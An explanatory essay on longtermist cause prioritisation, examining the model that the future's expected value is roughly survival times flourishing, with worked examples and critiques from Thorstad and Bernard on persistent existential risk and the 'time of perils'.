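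These are good reasons to doubt the view, but not to give it zero credence. Suppose someone gives it 20% credence and the linear view 80%. If both theories are scaled to have the same gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future, common-sense utopia is worth about 0.16 on average. If they are instead scaled to give common-sense utopia the same value, it is worth only about 10^−22, almost the same as if the person were certain of the linear view.

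## Reducing the distribution to survival and flourishing

After choosing a moral theory and deciding which futures count as near zero, a modeler can try to reduce the whole distribution to Surviving (S), the chance of avoiding a near-zero future this century, and Flourishing (F), the expected value of the future if we avoid one. In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell argue that the expected value of the future is roughly proportional to S × F.

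### Deriving the model

MacAskill and Trammell first separate an action's effects up to 2100 from its effects afterwards, which assumes that value is at least roughly additive over time. Longtermists think the later effects are far larger, so the model covers only those.

Either we survive this century or we don't, so the expected value of the future is:

S × E(value if we survive) + (1 − S) × E(value if we don't)

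The first assumption is that a future in which we don't survive is worth about zero. The near-zero band guarantees that its value is within 0.001 of zero, so we can drop the second term.

Surviving until 2100 doesn't guarantee surviving for the next billion years. Let q be the probability that a civilisation that survives this century also survives for some such enormous period. The first term then splits in two:

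S × q × E(value if we survive both periods) + S × (1 − q) × E(value if we survive only this century)

MacAskill and Trammell drop the second part because they assume that almost all value lies in the distant future, which a civilisation that fails early never reaches. This leaves S × q × F, where F is now the expected value of the future if we survive both periods.

They then assume that nothing we do changes q. If so, q multiplies the value of every option by the same amount and can't affect which is best, so they leave it out, which gives S × F. They also assume that F is positive, since otherwise raising S would do harm.

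S × F is therefore not quite the expected value of the future. If S is 0.8, F is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the expected value is 0.04, not 0.08. The model also can't represent a project that raises q from 0.50 to 0.51, although that would raise expected value by 2%, as much as raising S from 0.8 to 0.816. MacAskill and Trammell admit that the assumption about q isn't strictly true, but think that relaxing it would help their case, because efforts to make civilisation last look more like work on F than work on S. That is plausible for building wiser institutions, but less so for a permanent defence against engineered pandemics, which would lower the risk both this century and later.

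### Comparing the two numbers

If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001 to S × F, while raising F by one percentage point adds 0.008. The gain from raising F is larger by a factor of S/F, which is eight here.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare the effects of reducing each problem by the same proportion. Cutting the chance of not surviving (1 − S = 0.2) by 1% raises S by 0.002 and expected value by 0.0002. Cutting the shortfall in flourishing (1 − F = 0.9) by 1% raises F by 0.009 and expected value by 0.0072, which is 36 times as much.

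| S | F | Value of a point of F, relative to a point of S | Value of a 1% cut in 1 − F, relative to a 1% cut in 1 − S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell think any figure from the first row to the last is reasonable, but they lean towards the higher ones and settle on a ratio of about 100.

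The range is so wide because the second ratio is the odds of surviving divided by the odds that correspond to F:

[S/(1 − S)] ÷ [F/(1 − F)]

Odds change very quickly when a probability is near 0 or 1. Raising S from 0.95 to 0.99 increases its odds from 19 to 99. Lowering F from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts its odds by the same factor of about five. Together, the two changes multiply the ratio by 27.

The expected ratio is a poor guide to what someone should do. Forethought notes elsewhere in the series that it may be well above the median ratio for someone who gives some probability to the extreme rows. Suppose she thinks MacAskill and Trammell's three pairs of estimates (all the rows except the second) are equally likely. Her average ratio is about 3,400, but her expected gain from a 1% cut in 1 − F is only about 12 times her expected gain from a 1% cut in 1 − S. The ratio in the last row is huge mainly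 because a cut in 1 − S achieves almost nothing there, which doesn't show that survival work is a bad bet in the other two rows.

The argument about scale can hold even if survival is unlikely. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill points out that with F at 10% or less, non-flourishing is the larger problem as long as existential risk this century is below 90%. He adds that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. With S at 0.2 and F at 0.1, for example, the second ratio is only 2.25.

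Both ratios also treat 1 as the target for F. The resulting shortfall of 0.9 assumes that every surviving future could be about as good as a future that now has a one-in-ten-thousand chance. If people could raise F from 0.1 to at most 0.2, doing so would add 0.08 to expected value, and eliminating existential risk would add 0.02. The ratio would then be 4 instead of 36.

### How hard it is to raise either one

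The ratios measure the size of each problem, not how much anyone can do about it. Someone who could raise S by one percentage point should prefer that to raising F by a tenth of a point, even if she accepts the ratio of 36. MacAskill and Trammell say that if the case for working on flourishing fails, "it probably fails here".

They guess that flourishing gets 10 to 100 times less attention than survival, after adjusting for the quality of the work, and that it is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. They treat these factors as roughly cancelling out, which would leave flourishing's hundredfold advantage in scale intact, but they conclude only that flourishing is at least roughly as high a priority as survival. This caution is sensible because the factors could easily fail to cancel. If flourishing is 100 times harder to make progress on but only ten times as neglected, the hundredfold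 advantage shrinks to tenfold.

The evidence that flourishing is more neglected than survival also suggests that it is less tractable. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. MacAskill and Trammell expect some of this demand to turn into spending as people learn how serious the risks are, whereas hardly anyone wants to pay for distant galaxies to be used well. This demand also makes survival easier to work on, because it is easier to tell people about a danger they already want to avoid than to make them care about something new.

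A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for AI safety research, but rights for digital minds and rules for dividing up space need laws, and often treaties. If superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, a new field may not have time to produce anything useful.

MacAskill and Trammell argue, more hopefully, that tractability varies less than scale or neglect. Suppose doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it. If another problem is ten times harder, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. If it is ten times easier, a single doubling solves it completely, which must be rare for a large and neglected problem. They infer that most problems that seem tractable at all differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100. But a factor of 100 would be enough to cancel the entire difference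 in scale that they estimate.

They put more weight on experience. A decade ago, they were very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there were almost no organisations working on it to join or donate to. Now there are dozens. This is a real precedent, but people are more likely to remember the fields that took off than the ones that never did.

### When survival and quality depend on each other

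Someone who multiplies S by F has to estimate F for the worlds in which we survive, which may not be typical. The worlds a project *saves* may also differ from the worlds that would have survived anyway, as in the earlier example of peaceful and violent species.

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the second problem with two equally likely states of the world. If the world is well run, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. The average F is 10% and the average risk is 20%. Now suppose we learn that a project has prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The probability that the world is badly run rises from 50% to 0.19/0.2, or 95%. The expected value of the future we have saved is therefore:

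0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

Saving the world is about five times less valuable than the average F of 10% suggests.

The figure of 10% is also the wrong one to multiply by S. Well-run worlds are more likely to survive, so they make up more than half of the survivors. The expected value of the future is:

0.5 × 0.98 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.01 ≈ 0.096

Dividing by the 80% chance of survival gives an F of about 12%, which matches the model's definition of F. Multiplying 0.8 by 10% instead gives 0.080, which understates expected value by a sixth.

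This example therefore contains three averages: 10% across both states, 12% across the worlds that survive, and 1.9% across the worlds a project saves. The right average for valuing a reduction in risk depends on the project. A project that removes a twentieth of the risk in each state lowers overall risk by one percentage point, mostly in badly run worlds, and adds 0.00019 to expected value. An asteroid defence that lowers the risk by one point in both states adds 0.001. Under the model, the gain from either would be 0.0012.

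MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason to expect a similar problem for work on flourishing, and any such problem is probably smaller. If such work succeeded only in badly run worlds, the relevant chance of survival in their example would be 62% instead of 80%, which is proportionally a much smaller correction than the one from 10% to 1.9%.

Takeover risk can also be higher in the states where survival is worth more. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get out of a given amount of computing. If it is a lot, AI might become dangerous sooner and with less warning, so the risk of a takeover is higher. But each unit of computing could also support more value, so there is more to gain by preventing a takeover. With the same numbers as before but the values of F swapped, the state with a 38% risk has an F of 19% and the state with a 2% risk has an F of 1%. The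 futures we save are then worth 18.1% on average, while the average F among survivors is only 8%.

This example works only if we measure both states against the same best feasible future. If each state had its own scale, and better algorithms raised the value of the best future and the average one by the same factor, F would be the same in both. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument from badly run worlds is stronger, because it isn't clear how closely algorithmic efficiency is tied to either risk or value, but they call this debatable.

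### If survival is unlikely

Dependence is harder to handle if S is low. A forum reply to the model, *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, observes that if the chance of survival is 80%, most surviving worlds are fairly ordinary, but that if it is 1%, the surviving worlds are probably ones where something strange happened, such as terrorists destroying the data centres or civilisation collapsing before anyone could build dangerous AI.

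Worlds where we survive against expectations are hard to plan for. Suppose someone expects AI to kill everyone if governments behave about as sensibly as they usually do. We might survive because governments are unusually wise and heed early warnings, or because they are unusually foolish and start a nuclear war that halts AI development. Giving governments more power over AI companies could make the future better in the first case and worse in the second. The upheaval that saves us might also undo any policy adopted beforehand.

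Learning that we survived can change even the moral beliefs behind F. If humans are special in some way, animals may matter less, and machines may never match humans, which would make survival more likely. Survival would then be evidence that humans are special. In the post's example, it lowers someone's credence that animals have as much moral weight as humans from 59% to 34%.

The author recognises that if survival depends on something like a lucky random number at the start of one AI system's training, the surviving worlds may be normal in every other way, but expects most surviving worlds to be stranger than that. The author concludes that people who think survival is unlikely shouldn't focus on flourishing, even if the best futures are hundreds of times better than middling ones.

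If S is 0.01 and F is 0.1, eliminating existential risk would multiply expected value by 100 and perfecting surviving futures would multiply it by ten, so survival already has the larger scale. The difficulty of planning for strange worlds matters more to someone who thinks F is far below 1%, because flourishing has the larger scale only in that case.

### Risk that never goes away

Leaving out q assumes that we can treat the risks of later centuries as a fixed background. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* how much that background matters. In his simplest model, each century is worth v, every existential catastrophe is an extinction, and the risk of one is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then:

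v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

If we eliminate this century's risk but can't affect the risk in later centuries, the expected value rises from v(1 − r)/r to v/r, a gain of v whatever r is. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds fv. Halving it from 20% to 10% therefore adds as much value as halving it from 2% to 1%, because when r is higher, the cut in risk is larger but the future it protects has less expected value.

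Thorstad concludes that people who think existential risk is very high have *less* reason to think that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Assuming that value grows over time raises their estimate of that value surprisingly little. Let v be the value of this century. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth almost 50,000v when the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 4.5v when it is 20%. If every century is instead worth v and the risk is 20%, even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only five-ninths of v.

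A persistent risk of 20% per century would also undermine a step in the derivation of S × F. The chance of surviving another 50 centuries would be about one in 70,000, so most of the future's expected value would lie in the next few dozen centuries. MacAskill and Trammell then couldn't leave out the value of civilisations that fail early.

But persistent risk gives little reason to favour survival over flourishing. In the simple model with a 20% risk, raising the chance of surviving this century from 80% to 81% adds 0.05v, as does making every future century 1.25% better. If later risks were lower, both gains would be larger by the same factor. Thorstad's argument therefore mostly weakens the claim that either kind of work is far more valuable than helping people today.

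Uncertainty about how high the risk is does affect the comparison. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% in every century. Eliminating this century's risk is worth v in both cases, so its expected value is v. Multiplying the average risk this century, about 10%, by the average value of the future for a civilisation that survives the century, about 500v, would give 50v. That is too high because nearly all the preventable catastrophes are in the riskier case, where the future is worth much less.

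*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) finds the same kind of error in a well-known estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie multiplied separate estimates of how many catastrophes to expect and how many years of life each would take, although a riskier future contains fewer years of life to lose. On their most favourable estimates of the risk, a biosecurity programme saves a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad assumes that total existential risk is 20% a century and that the programme reduces only this century's risk, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for global health charities.

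### The time of perils

The usual reply is that risk is high now because humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it has dangerous technology but hasn't yet learned to control it. On this view, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there if we get through.

Thorstad adds this to his model. The risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level, *l*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

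fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − *l*)/*l*

The first part, which can't exceed fv, is the gain during the perilous period. The second is the gain from being more likely to reach safety. The table gives the total, in multiples of v, for a 10% cut when the perilous risk is 20% a century.

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
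| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

(At one point the paper gives a value of 160 for two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but that figure belongs to a later risk of 0.01%.)

The reply works only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to do a lot to survive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

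Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the period of high risk to be short. One is that humanity will become wiser, but defenders of this view rarely explain how wisdom would lower the risk by a factor of hundreds. Another comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. A third is that settling other planets would protect us. This would help against asteroids, but Ord estimates this century's existential risk from natural causes at one in ten thousand and the total at one in six. A hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars.

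These are good objections to the mechanisms Thorstad discusses, but he deliberately sets aside the one that many people who worry about AI rely on. They think a powerful AI that shared human goals could permanently prevent both hostile AI and other disasters. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023) quotes one defender who thinks a civilisation that survives has a better than even chance of reaching permanent safety in this way within a few centuries. If so, its life expectancy would be at least half what it would be if safety were certain, which is still enormous.

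Bernard notes that even a 10% credence in this story could make reducing existential risk far more valuable than other causes. In Thorstad's model, someone might give a 10% chance to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and otherwise expect a 20% risk per century forever. They would value a 10% cut in this century's risk at about 16v, compared with 0.1v if they gave the hopeful scenario no chance.

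But Bernard lists 18 premises that the AI version might need, including that aligned AI is possible, that it can deal with every other serious risk, and that its protection will last. If each has a 90% chance given the others, the chance of all 18 is 15%. If each has a 75% chance, it is about 0.6%, and the same cut is worth only about v. Bernard doesn't claim that all 18 are necessary, so the true chance is probably higher, but he thinks a low credence is reasonable. He says anyone who relies on this story alone may have to let probabilities below 1% drive their decisions.

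### What an average hides

Even if survival and quality were independent and later risks were fixed, two distributions with the same S and F could still differ in ways that should change someone's plans. The two invented distributions below both have S = 0.8 and F = 0.1.

| Value of the future if we survive | Two clusters | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91% | – |
| 0.02 | – | 50% |
| 0.1 | – | 30% |
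| 0.2 | – | 15% |
| 0.5 | – | 4% |
| 1 | 9% | 1% |

(The percentages for two clusters are rounded from ten elevenths and one eleventh.)

The model treats the two distributions as the same, but some projects have very different effects on them. One project reduces existential risk by a percentage point. A fairer way of dividing up space raises the value of futures worth between 0.1 and 0.5 by a quarter and doesn't change the others. A campaign doubles the chance that people who aim for the very best future succeed, and the added probability comes from the worst surviving futures. A strong world government halves existential risk, but its rigid laws prevent any future from being worth more than 0.5.

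| Project | Expected value with two clusters | Expected value if spread out |
|---|---|---|
| No project | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Lower existential risk by one point | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Fairer division of space | 0.080 | 0.096 |
| Campaign for the very best future | 0.152 | 0.088 |
| Strong world government | 0.049 | 0.086 |

The fairer division is the best option if futures are spread out, but it has no effect if they fall into two clusters, because then there are no middling futures to improve. The world government raises S from 0.8 to 0.9 in both cases. If futures are spread out, it lowers F only from 0.1 to 0.095, so it is good overall. If they fall into two clusters, it is terrible, because most of the value comes from the futures it rules out, and F drops to about 0.055.

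The model is correct for all of these projects, since anyone who knew how each would change S and F could multiply the new values and get every figure in the table. The formula that MacAskill and Assadi use to split an action's impact into two parts works for any distribution for the same reason. But finding a project's effect on F requires knowing which futures it would change and how likely they are, and this can't be worked out from S and F. An F of 0.1 is also compatible with a substantial chance of futures worse than extinction, provided that good ones outweigh them.

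### When flourishing is close to zero

As the discussion of the near-zero band showed, counting non-survival as zero can cause a large error if the future's expected value is itself tiny. Let N now be the average value of the futures in which we don't survive. The full expression, before allowing for later risk, is:

S × F + (1 − S) × N

The second term is negligible for every pair of estimates in MacAskill and Trammell's range.

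N becomes important for someone who thinks a good future needs many independent things to go right and is pessimistic about survival. Suppose her S is 0.2, her F is 0.002, and her N is 0.001, perhaps because most of the catastrophes she expects are AI takeovers that leave a few contented humans. Futures with survival then contribute 0.0004 to expected value and the others contribute 0.0008, so S × F leaves out two-thirds of the total.

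Moving one percentage point of probability from non-survival to survival now adds 0.01 × (0.002 − 0.001) = 0.00001, half of what the model implies. Making the average takeover 10% better would add 0.00008, as much as raising S by eight percentage points, but S × F leaves out that gain.
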